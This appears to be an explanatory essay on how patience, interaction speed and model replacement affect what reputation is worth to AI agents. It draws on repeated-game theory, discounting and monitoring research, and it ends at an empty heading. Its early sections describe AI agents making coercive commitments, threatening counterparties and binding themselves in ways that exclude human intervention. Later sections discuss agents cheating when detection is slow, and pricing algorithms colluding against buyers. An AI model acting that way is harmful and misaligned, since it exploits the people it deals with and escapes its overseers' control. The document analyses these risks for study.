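# How patience, interaction speed and model replacement affect what reputation is worth to AI agents

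## Why reputation might restrain aggressive commitments

A reputation is what others expect of an agent based on what they know of its past conduct. Reputations explain much honest dealing that no court enforces. For example, a shopkeeper who will see the same customers next week has a reason not to short-change them today. The same reasoning may extend to AI agents, which are software systems that use a trained model to carry out tasks by themselves. They can already make purchases, send emails and run code. As people and firms let these agents bargain for them, it matters how much the agents have to lose by bullying or cheating the other side.

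### The commitment race

Suppose two agents must divide 100. If both stay flexible, they split it evenly. Either can instead irreversibly commit in advance to "80 or nothing". An agent facing a committed opponent does best to accept 20, since refusing leaves it with nothing, so whoever commits first gets 80. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 160 and both get nothing.

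Each agent wants to bind itself first and knows that the other does too. When neither can observe the other in time, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the only equilibrium that treats the two agents alike, each binds itself with probability 0.6. Both therefore bind themselves in 36% of encounters, destroying the whole 100, and each agent receives 32 on average, compared with 50 from an even split.

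Human negotiators use the same tactic. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, mentions a union leader who has repeatedly announced that they will resign unless wages rise by half, which makes it hard for them to settle for much less. The result is harsher than the example above in Pei's model of a one-off negotiation, where players can commit, at a small cost, to demanding any share from half upwards, but in equilibrium never commit to less than the whole. A player does better by choosing at random between demanding everything and staying flexible than by committing to a moderate share.

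In a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this worry for advanced AI agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unjust the threat's origin. Both habits make it advantageous to commit early, so agents bind themselves sooner than they otherwise would, when they know least about each other. ("Early" here depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment, not necessarily on which commits first in time.) In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for a fair division,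 and they can give different answers. The two systems meet years later and end up in all-out war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, described a more modest version in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. Neither demand is outrageous, but the delay in verification is enough to leave them with incompatible commitments.

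AI systems may find it easier than people to make binding commitments, since they could bind themselves by altering their own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents commitment as a natural remedy where agents cannot trust each other, but also points out that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. Some commitments are credible only if no human can step in, which gives people a reason to leave more of the decision to the AI system.

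Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is a big one, and the 2019 post suggests why it might not be. In most ordinary circumstances the stakes are low enough for reputation to dominate. Even a purely calculating child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying tomorrow. Reputation can also restrain the aggressor, since an agent that will face many later counterparties may gain 80 today but then get worse terms, or no terms, from everyone who hears about it. Kokotajlo doubted that this would hold for very capable systems. Their threats might be so devastating that future dealings matter little by comparison, some of them might be hard to retaliate against, and they might not believe that they live among other powerful agents. The strength of the argument from reputation therefore depends on how much future business is at stake, which can be calculated.

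### How the future deters cheating

The standard model for the calculation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. The table gives one player's payoffs; the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Other cooperates | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cheat** | 5 | 1 |

A player who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two players who meet only once therefore both cheat and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

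Suppose they play repeatedly, with no known last round. Game theorists call this a repeated game. They compare payoffs from different rounds using a discount factor, δ, which is a number between 0 and 1. Each payoff is multiplied by δ once for every round of delay. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes next round and 8.1 if it comes the round after. The discount factor can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next round, or both.

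Suppose each player follows a trigger strategy: cooperate until the other cheats, then cheat for ever. A player who always cooperates collects 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A player who cheats now collects 5 at once and 1 in every round after that, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

Cheating yields more than cooperating at δ = 0.4 (about 5.7 against 5) but much less at δ = 0.9 (14 against 30). *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the general threshold for δ as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual cheating. The threshold rises with g, so players must be more patient when cheating is more tempting. In the table g is 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

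The division of 100 works the same way. Suppose agents split it evenly until one binds itself to taking 80, and every later counterparty responds by binding first against the offender, who then does best to accept 20. The aggressive commitment gains the offender 30 once and loses it 30 in every later round, so it is no longer profitable once the discount factor reaches 1/2. If later counterparties can refuse to deal with the offender, the loss rises to 50 a round and the threshold falls to 3/8. This puts numbers on the reply to Kokotajlo, that a patient agent with enough future business should not bind itself to 80.

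The calculation assumes, among other things, that later counterparties know what happened. Two partners who keep meeting remember it themselves, but strangers need some way to learn it and need to agree on how to respond. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys models with large populations and finds that the scope for cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in several social dilemmas, repeated play sustained cooperation significantly better than information about a stranger's past did. Noisy or late information weakens deterrence further.

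The other assumption is that nobody knows when the game will end. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. The threat to stop cooperating then deters nobody in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the classic example, since with a fixed final round its only equilibrium has both players cheating throughout. Even with a known last round, cooperation can survive until near the end if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other follows some fixed plan whether or not it is to their advantage. The same doubt also lets players build reputations for toughness.

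### The folk theorem

The trigger strategy illustrates a much more general result, called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. The theorem relies on two definitions. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some mixture of the single-round game's outcomes produces it.

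In its basic form, the theorem applies to any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than their minimax value. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which those are exactly the players' average payoffs. A player's average payoff is the discounted sum of their payoffs multiplied by 1 − δ, which puts it on the same scale as the payoff from a single round. This version assumes that players see each other's past actions and can coordinate on a public random signal.

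A Nash equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out when the time came. Fudenberg and Maskin removed this weakness for players who discount the future. They proved that, with two players, a subgame-perfect equilibrium supports each such set of payoffs whenever the discount factor is above some threshold below 1. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, carrying out the threats is in the players' own interest. If either player departs from the agreed path, both hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the path. A further departure restarts the count. With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can reward those who did the punishing. Without it the theorem can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin describe three players who always receive identical payoffs,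 so that nobody can hurt another without suffering equally. However patient these players are, they cannot sustain the harshest outcomes.

The folk theorem implies that patient agents can sustain fair outcomes, but also unfair and wasteful ones. In the division of 100, the minimax value is 20, so patient agents can sustain an even split forever. They can also sustain 75 for one and 25 for the other, or a pattern in which they split evenly in half the rounds and both get nothing in the rest, for an average of 25 apiece. A permanent split of 80 to 20 doesn't even require patience, because if one side always binds itself and the other always yields, neither gains by changing course alone. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem because it shows that repetition does not rule out a world in which whoever commits first dictates terms permanently. Uncertainty about the opponent does not settle which outcome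 will occur either, since Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, with two players, different assumptions about how the opponent might be irrational can produce the same full range of outcomes.

Experiments with people support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, in which a random draw decided after each round whether the game continued. By their seventh repeated game, participants cooperated in the opening round 49% of the time where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% of the time where it could not. So the threshold matters, but even above it participants cooperated only about half the time overall, and in some games well above it they almost never did.

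Part of the explanation is the risk of trusting the wrong partner. Under a stricter test, cooperating must still be the best choice against someone who is equally likely to play the trigger strategy or to always cheat. With the payoffs in the table above, this raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6. The cooperation rate was higher in games that passed the stricter test, but still only 56%. If AI agents resemble people in this, their patience would make restraint possible without making it likely.

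In the repeated version of Pei's model, the last successful division becomes the default for the next negotiation. When players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player who demands everything then usually runs into the other's commitment to half, and that period's surplus is lost. This is about the most encouraging result the theory offers, though it shows only that such equilibria exist. Patience restrains aggression in the model only if what players do now affects later terms. When the default changes independently of their actions and they respond only to the current default, they commit only to demanding the whole surplus, however patient they are.

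### Whose reputation?

With people, it is usually clear where that trace attaches. With an AI agent, it could attach to at least four things. If a wholesaler's purchasing agent forces a small supplier into a ruinous contract, the supplier may hold it against the agent account, the named identity under which the agent trades, with its ratings and history. It may blame the principal, the person or body for whom the agent acts, which here is the wholesaler. Or it may grow wary of the model, the trained network that produced the behaviour and that may be serving thousands of other buyers at the same time, or of the developer, the company that trained the model.

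It is not clear whether the user, the developer or the agent is responsible for what the agent does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the agent as acting on authority delegated by the user, much as a human agent would, but within limits set by the developer, a third party. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the person who is legally responsible is typically absent when the agent acts, and no sanction reaches the agent itself. Agents can also create sub-agents for part of a task and often destroy them when it is done, so a bad record on such a sub-agent deters nobody.

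In theory, whether reputation restrains an agent depends on who or what bears the reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats the account as the bearer and considers the case where no verified, lasting principal stands behind it. If whoever controls the account can easily drop it and open another, losing a good reputation need not be permanent, and reputation alone may fail to discipline anyone. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) instead treats language models as the players, each advising many clients, and proves a folk theorem for them. When a model's advice strays too often from the agreed pattern, the other models hold it to its minimax payoff for a set number of periods. Because the record follows the model across all its clients, switching accounts would not help.

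People often cannot tell which bearer of a reputation they are dealing with. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators of a harmful act need to know which system acted and under whose authority. The tools proposed for this, such as verifiable identities for agents and identifiers for single instances of a model, were still at an early stage in November 2025.

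Two questions remain about reputation as a restraint on AI agents. The first is whether they have more to lose than people do. An agent that closes thousands of deals a day and cares about distant payoffs could have more future business at risk than any human merchant, while an agent that exists for one task has none. The second is whether an agent's reputation survives its replacement. Developers retrain and retire models, so a good reputation is worth protecting only if it passes to the successor and whoever makes today's decisions has some stake in what the successor will earn.

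## What makes an agent patient

A patient agent values next year's payoffs nearly as much as today's. Its patience depends on its effective discount rate, the yearly rate at which future payoffs lose value for it. That rate reflects how much the agent dislikes waiting, what it could earn elsewhere in the meantime, and how likely the relationship is to end before the payoff arrives.

### The parts of a discount rate

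Pure time preference is economists' term for a dislike of waiting for its own sake. An agent with a pure time preference of 3% a year is indifferent between $100 today and a guaranteed $103 in a year, even if it could do nothing useful with the money in the meantime.

An agent that does not mind waiting may still discount the future because it has other uses for the money. If a trading firm can earn 7% on other investments, it should not give up 100 today to keep a customer who will be worth 105 next year. An agent that can borrow and invest freely at 7% should discount future money at 7%, whatever its pure time preference. That preference then affects only when it spends the money. Pure time preference matters more for an agent that cannot move money between years.

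The relationship may also end. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combines this risk with impatience in a single discount factor. If r is the discount rate and h is the probability that the relationship ends within the period, then

δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r).

With a discount rate r of 7% and a yearly chance of ending h of 3%, a payoff due in a year has a weight of 0.907 today, almost the same as with a discount rate of 10% and no risk (0.909). When both rates are low, the effective discount rate is roughly their sum. Since a constant chance of ending has the same effect as impatience, a counterparty cannot tell from an agent's choices alone whether the agent dislikes waiting or expects to be gone soon.

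*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how economics, psychology, biology and machine learning treat discounting, and arrives at one rule for all four, which is that an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than its discount rate. Only the difference between the two rates affects the decision, so slow growth in the reward has the same effect as impatience. An agent selling into a market that shrinks by 20% a year has as little reason to protect its reputation as an agent that sells into a stable market but has a discount rate 20 points higher.

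### Agents that do not age

Ageing explains little of human impatience. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those that researchers observe in people and animals. The yearly risk of death for people in their mid-sixties is only about 1 to 1.6%, so an AI agent, which does not age, would be only slightly more patient than a 65-year-old if it shared all of that person's other reasons for discounting.

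Many of those other reasons apply to software. The principal may have a short horizon, cancel the service or go out of business. Unpredictable rewards also discourage waiting. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, an agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, facing rewards with a yearly volatility of 30%, should act as if those rewards grew 9 percentage points more slowly. This is several times the effect of mortality at 65. Households close to subsistence can hardly save in the model, so they appear to have very high discount rates even when their pure time preference is the same as everyone else's. An agent account with barely enough budget to keep running could be in the same position.

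Training can also build in impatience. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, developers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Tannira and Bettencourt describe such agents as "impatient by design". However, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the discount factor also keeps the sum of endless rewards finite and makes the learning procedure converge. Researchers therefore often tune it without claiming that it represents an agent's preferences. It also doesn't translate directly into a yearly discount rate, since a step may be one move in a game or one command to a computer. Experiments are needed to find out how patient trained models are. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most language models at least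 cooperated more when the stated discount factor was higher.

The length of task that a model can complete measures its capability, not its patience. A model could finish a month-long project and still give no weight to how customers will treat it next year. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a "50% time horizon" of about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it expected the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. This does not mean that the model works, or plans ahead, for nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas a thousand short dealings with the same customers could matter a great deal to an agent's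 reputation.

### The value of a reputation

Suppose an agent earns one unit more per year with a good reputation than with a bad one. Let ρ be the effective discount rate from everything except model replacement, such as a 7% return elsewhere plus a 3% yearly chance that the customers disappear. The developer replaces the model k times a year on average, at unpredictable times. Each successor keeps a share θ of the reputation's value. This share depends on whether others have reason to trust the successor as they trusted its predecessor.

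The value of the reputation today, V, follows from treating it like any other asset. To be worth V, an asset has to return ρV a year. This one pays 1 a year in income and loses k(1 − θ)V a year on average through replacement. So ρV = 1 − k(1 − θ)V, which gives

V = 1/(ρ + k(1 − θ)).

With ρ = 0.10 and k = 2, V is 0.48 if successors inherit nothing, 3.3 if they inherit 90%, and 10 if they inherit everything. If the agent's reputation brings in 100,000 a year and successors inherit nothing, the agent comes out ahead by ruining it for a one-off gain of 50,000. If successors inherit everything, the gain would have to exceed 1 million.

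More patience hardly changes the first of these figures. Cutting ρ to zero would raise V only from 0.48 to 0.50, whereas raising the inherited share from zero to 90% multiplies V by seven. This holds as long as replacement destroys more value each year than discounting does, which is when k(1 − θ) is greater than ρ. Once successors inherit everything, V depends only on ρ, and halving ρ doubles V to 20.

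These values are upper limits on what an agent has at stake, because they assume that others discover misconduct at once and never forgive it.

### How often developers replace models

A customer that stays with one version until the developer withdraws it faces a k of roughly 0.6 to 1. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* schedule as of November 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 14 months and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 16. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and GPT-4.1 a month later, 21 months after its release. Google withdrew the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro after exactly a year and scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash for retirement after about 16 months.

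Customers who always use the newest version change models much more often. Judging by the dates in Anthropic's schedule, seven new versions of Claude Opus followed Opus 4 between May 2025 and September 2026, or about five a year. The tracker endoflife.date, which accepts corrections from the public, lists eight new versions of OpenAI's main model in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about six a year. Google also offers aliases, which are model names that switch automatically to the latest stable release, so some customers get new versions without choosing them.

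The k of 2 in the example lies between these extremes. It is close to the rate at which OpenAI replaced its chat variants, since the chat versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 each lasted between five and eight months. The table gives V for slow, medium and fast rates of replacement, with ρ = 0.10 throughout.

| Replacements a year | Nothing inherited | Half inherited | 90% inherited | All inherited |
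|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75** | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| **2** | 0.48 | 0.91 | 3.3 | 10 |
| **5** | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 10 |

Ignoring retirement, a 65-year-old trader with the same ρ and a 1 to 1.6% yearly risk of death has a reputation worth about 9 times its yearly earnings. To match that, an agent whose model is replaced every 16 months would have to pass on 98 or 99% of its reputation at each replacement. So if a person and an AI agent earn the same yearly income from their reputations, the agent will usually have less at stake unless it passes on nearly all of its reputation.

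The rows of the table differ less in practice than they appear to, because k and θ probably rise together. A minor update should change a model's behaviour less than a new generation does, and so give others less reason to discard the model's reputation. Five updates a year that each preserve 95% of a reputation together preserve about 77% of it, slightly more than one replacement a year that preserves 75%.

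Uncertainty about k also raises the average value of a reputation. Suppose successors inherit nothing and k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5. The average k is still 2, but the average V is 0.97, twice the earlier figure, because the reputation is worth so much more if replacement is slow. Tannira and Bettencourt use the same kind of averaging to explain why people's discount rates often fall with delay. If the hazard is unknown, a relationship that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard.

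### Known and unknown end dates

The formula assumes that nobody can predict when the next replacement will come. If the developer instead replaces the model exactly every six months, the reputation loses value as the next replacement approaches. When successors inherit nothing, its value falls from 0.49 just after a replacement to zero just before the next one, when the agent has nothing to lose by cheating. When successors inherit 90% of the reputation, its value falls only from 3.4 to 3.1.

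A known last day can also undermine cooperation long before it arrives, because players reason backward from the final round, a process called backward induction. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly 8 rounds with one that may stop after any round and has an expected length of 8. After seven rounds, the fixed game has one round left, while the random game, if it is still going, has an expected 8 to come, just as it did at the start. Giving the random game a final round, however distant, would remove this advantage. The folk theorem also fails if the chance of ending approaches certainty over time, as the risk of death does for people, even if it never reaches certainty. In this one respect, an ageless agent is better off than a person, provided its risk of replacement stays roughly constant.

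However, cooperation unravels only if both players know the end date and each knows that the other knows it. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models two partners who each know when they will leave, but not when the other will. The partnership ends when either leaves. In each round, they choose whether to work. Working might lower the worker's payoff by 1 and raise the partner's by 2. A partner with two rounds left knows that the end is near, but the other probably does not, and will work in the next round only if this partner works now. Giving up 1 now to gain 2 in the next round is worthwhile, so a partner shirks only in the last round before leaving. If the two dates are independent, cooperation is possible under the same condition as when neither partner knows either date.

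Cooperation is harder when the partners may have the same leaving date, for instance because their employer is closing. With the payoffs above, once the chance of a shared date reaches one in three, a simple threat to stop working no longer sustains cooperation, because a partner close to leaving expects the other to shirk in the next round anyway. Salmi proves that cooperation can still survive as long as a shared date isn't certain. The partners work reliably while their dates are far off and begin to shirk at random as the dates approach. As the risk of ending in any one round shrinks, their average payoffs approach those of full cooperation.

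Reputation is therefore worth least when a model's retirement date is publicly announced. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its generally available ones. After the announcement, two agents whose records will disappear with the model both know the last day. With 60 days left, an agent's reputation is worth at most 0.16, compared with 1.2 for a model that lasts 16 months on average and could be retired at any time. It may be worth even less, because counterparties who expect cheating near the end will stop dealing earlier.

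Real retirements are usually less abrupt. For most of a model's life, Anthropic gives only a date before which it will not retire the model (9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2), so nobody knows the last day. Customers can also switch earlier, and their counterparties may not know when they will, so this case is closer to Salmi's private dates. Retirement may also be incomplete, as with Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. The agent account and the principal can also continue with a different model, in which case retirement on a known date destroys only the part of the reputation that the new model does not inherit.

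Salmi suggests that organisations may do better to tell employees about coming changes privately, so that cooperation lasts longer. AI developers could hardly do the same, because customers need time to test a replacement before the old model stops working.

### How people respond to the chance of another round

Dal Bó and Fréchette also used their pooled data to estimate how often people cooperate in the first round at different continuation probabilities (the chance that another round follows). With the payoffs used for the table below, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability is at least one third. When it is at least one half, cooperation also passes the stricter test, which allows for a partner who might always cheat.

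| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First repeated game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners respond weakly to the chance of future rounds. In their first game, raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increases cooperation by 13 percentage points. By the fifteenth game, the same change adds 61 points. This explains why early experiments, in which people played a single repeated game at each setting, left researchers unsure whether the chance of another round mattered much.

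Beginners seem to estimate accurately how long the games will last. When the expected length was 2 rounds, participants guessed 1.96 on average, and when it was 4 they guessed 3.81. They learn partly from how other people behave. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. But where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that it fell to low levels as people kept playing.

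In another experiment in the survey, participants wrote down complete strategies for a game with a strong temptation to cheat. Cooperation could be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round was at least 72%, and it passed the stricter test at 82% or above. The share of participants who chose to cheat in every round was 53% when the chance of another round was 50%, 47% at 75%, 14% at 90% and 22% at 95%. Patience just above the theoretical minimum made little difference, which suggests that a reputation must be worth clearly more than the gain from cheating before it changes what most people do.

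People also behave differently when they know which round is the last. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people cooperated significantly more in games that ended at random than in fixed-length games with the same expected number of rounds. A later experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no such difference on average, although contributions fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed. In several experiments that Salmi cites, players who had played a similar game before stopped cooperating earlier as a known end approached. If AI agents learn in the same way, announced retirement dates will reduce cooperation more as agents gain experience of them.

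## How the speed of interaction changes incentives

An agent that cheats keeps benefiting until others find out and respond, a delay called the detection lag. Two AI agents may answer each other within seconds, so cheating between them could stop benefiting the cheater almost at once. This might make up for much of what agents lose through frequent replacement, but only if others learn quickly and clearly what an agent has done.

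### Detection lag

Suppose an honest agent earns a steady π a year from its partners. If it cheats, it earns an extra g a year for t years, which is the detection lag. Its partners then see exactly what it did and stop dealing with it. At an effective discount rate of ρ, honesty is worth π/ρ today and cheating is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ, where e is about 2.718. Honesty is at least as good if and only if

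ρt ≤ ln(1 + π/g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The discount rate and the detection lag appear only as a product, so halving the lag does as much for honesty as halving the discount rate. With perfect monitoring, speed and patience are interchangeable.

The table compares a person whose ρ is 0.10 with an AI agent that also loses its whole record at each replacement, twice a year on average, which raises its ρ to 2.10. It shows how large g can be, as a multiple of π, before each does better by cheating.

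| Detection lag | Person (ρ = 0.10) | AI agent (ρ = 2.10) |
|---|---|---|
| **One year** | 9.5 | 0.14 |
| **One month** | 120 | 5.2 |
| **One day** | 3,650 | 173 |
| **One minute** | 5.3 million | 250,000 |

When partners take equally long to notice misconduct, the person always resists more temptation than the AI agent. But if the agent's partners notice within about a day and a half, it resists at least as much temptation as a person whose partners take a month.

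The huge numbers in the last row don't mean that faster detection gives the agent more to lose. Its reputation is still worth just under half a year of honest income, and an agent that earns 250,000 times the honest rate by cheating collects that much in one minute. Fast detection limits how much an agent can take before others respond, so it works well against misconduct that pays off gradually, such as overcharging or skimping on quality. It does little against an agent that can empty an account in a single transfer.

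Acting fast does not by itself shorten the lag before partners respond to cheating. Suppose two agents both have a ρ of 2.10, but one closes 1,000 deals a day and the other closes one. If their partners share information only once a month, both agents have a discount factor of 0.84 over that month. The faster agent appears extremely patient from one deal to the next, with a discount factor of 0.999994, but it can cheat in about 30,000 deals before anyone responds, so the relevant factor is the monthly one. Faster dealing multiplies honest and dishonest income alike, so g/π and the temptation to cheat stay the same.

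### Fast reactions in the laboratory

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction speed affects cooperation among students in California. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment, and each saw the other's choice almost immediately. Two other versions had eight rounds or one round in the same 60 seconds. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated throughout, and a player who cooperated while the other cheated earned nothing. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent cooperating with each other, after some practice, under four sets of payoffs.

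| Payoff for cheating a cooperator | Payoff when both cheat | Continuous | Eight rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14** | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| **18** | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| **14** | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| **18** | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Players knew the game would end after 60 seconds, so backward induction predicts constant cheating in every version. In the continuous game, the typical pair reached mutual cooperation within about three seconds and kept cooperating until the last few seconds. When one player cheated, the other typically cheated too 0.6 seconds later, so cheating nearly always gained less than one cent. Many players seem to have cheated out of boredom or to test their partner. When cooperation broke down before the last ten seconds, 85% of pairs eventually went back to cooperating.

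To explain this, Friedman and Oprea assume that people ignore very small losses. A player who plans to cooperate until the end unless the other cheats first loses at most (x + y − 10)τ points compared with the best possible reply to the other's plan. Here x is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, y is the payoff when both cheat, and τ is the reaction lag as a fraction of the whole game. With x = 18, y = 4 and a human reaction lag of 1% of the game, the maximum loss is 0.12 points. In the eight-round game, the lag is 12.5% and the maximum loss is 1.5 points, which is harder to ignore.

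The explanation implies that cooperation should fall steadily as the lag grows. In a second set of sessions, Friedman and Oprea kept these payoffs and divided the 60 seconds into 2 to 60 rounds. Cooperation stayed low with 2 or 4 rounds. It rose almost linearly as the rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the level seen in continuous time.

High speed also changes the effect of a known end date, which discourages cooperation in slower games. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) compared fixed and random endings in games where players could react almost instantly. Cooperation was about equally common under both in games that lasted 60 seconds on average, and more common with a fixed ending in games of 20 seconds. With experience, players waited until closer to the end to cheat. In the published version, Bigoni,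 Casari and colleagues (2015) conclude that fixed endings make cooperation easier in continuous time. Announcing a model's retirement date may therefore harm cooperation less when agents can see and answer each other's moves at once, since an agent would gain from cheating only in the last moments of a notice period of 60 days or more.

Airlines provide an example from outside the laboratory. In the early 1990s a computerised system called ATPCO began to let them change fares rapidly and monitor their rivals' fares. Friedman and Oprea report that, according to the US Department of Justice, this helped airlines keep prices high together, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. The case does not isolate the effect of speed, because the system also made rivals' fares easier to see. But it fits the formula, which predicts that high prices will be even easier to sustain when pricing algorithms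 can see and match a rival's price cut within seconds. Faster detection can therefore help agents cooperate in ways that harm others, as when sellers collude against buyers.

### When signals are noisy

Partners often cannot see what an agent did. They see a late delivery, a complaint or a disappointing result, any of which can also follow honest work. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) proved that speed and patience affect cooperation differently when monitoring is imperfect in this way. They compare a lower interest rate, which represents greater patience, with a shorter period during which players cannot change their actions and a shorter wait before players see accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three changes have the same effect. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but once the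 rate is low, shorter periods and faster reports both make it harder.

The reason is the harm done by false alarms. Suppose two partners can each gain g by cheating, and both lose their cooperative income π if the partnership breaks down. Cheating is deterred only if bad signals sometimes cause a breakdown. Honest partners get bad signals too, so their partnership will sometimes break down. Let p be the chance that one period's signals cause a breakdown when both partners are honest, and q the chance when one of them cheats. The likelihood ratio l = q/p measures how strongly the signals point to cheating.

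Cheating raises the chance of a breakdown by q − p, and to deter it, the expected loss from this increase must be at least g. Honest partners face the same loss with probability p, so false alarms cost them at least g × p/(q − p), which equals g/(l − 1). The highest average payoff that each partner can get, if both always suffer together when a breakdown occurs, is therefore

v = π − g/(l − 1).

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, derive the same formula for one long-lived player who meets a series of partners, each only once. An AI agent that deals with many strangers who can all see its record is in a similar position.

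#### Bad news

In what economists call the bad news case, cheating makes some event, such as a complaint, more frequent. Suppose that π and g are both 1, ρ is 0.05, and honest partners receive one complaint a year on average. When periods are very short, a period almost never contains more than one complaint, so l is the complaint rate under cheating divided by the rate under honesty.

If cheating raises the rate to three complaints a year, l is 3. The partners can still cooperate, but false alarms reduce the value of cooperation from 1 under perfect monitoring to 0.5. To achieve this value, the partners let one complaint in twenty, chosen at random, end the partnership for good. An honest partnership then lasts 20 years on average.

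If cheating raises the rate to only 1.5 complaints a year, l is 1.5 and false alarms would reduce the payoff by 2, which is more than cooperation is worth. Very short periods therefore destroy cooperation, and more patience cannot restore it because ρ does not appear in the formula.

Longer periods can help, because the partners then judge several years' complaints together. Suppose ρ is 0.03 and each partner can change its conduct only once every three years. Honest partners expect 3 complaints in that time, and a partnership with one cheat expects 4.5. The chance of seven or more is 3.4% if both are honest and 16.9% if one cheats, so l is about 5. If seven or more complaints usually end the partnership, cooperation is worth 0.75. But at a ρ of 0.05, no period length works in this example, because any period long enough for the complaints to be informative also gives a cheat too much time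 to profit.

#### Good news

Cheating may instead make a good event less frequent. Suppose that an honest agent receives 12 good reviews a year on average and a cheating agent receives none. If partners respond day by day, they can only punish the absence of a review, which is weak evidence of cheating because an honest agent also has no review on 97% of days. The likelihood ratio is then 1.03, and the loss from false alarms would be about 30 times g.

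If the same partners wait six months, an honest agent has only a 0.25% chance of getting no review, so false alarms do almost no harm. As periods become very short, good news cannot sustain any cooperation, however large the difference between the two review rates. A counterparty that reconsiders its trust in an agent after every deal should therefore give more weight to complaints than to missing praise.

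#### The gain from delayed reports

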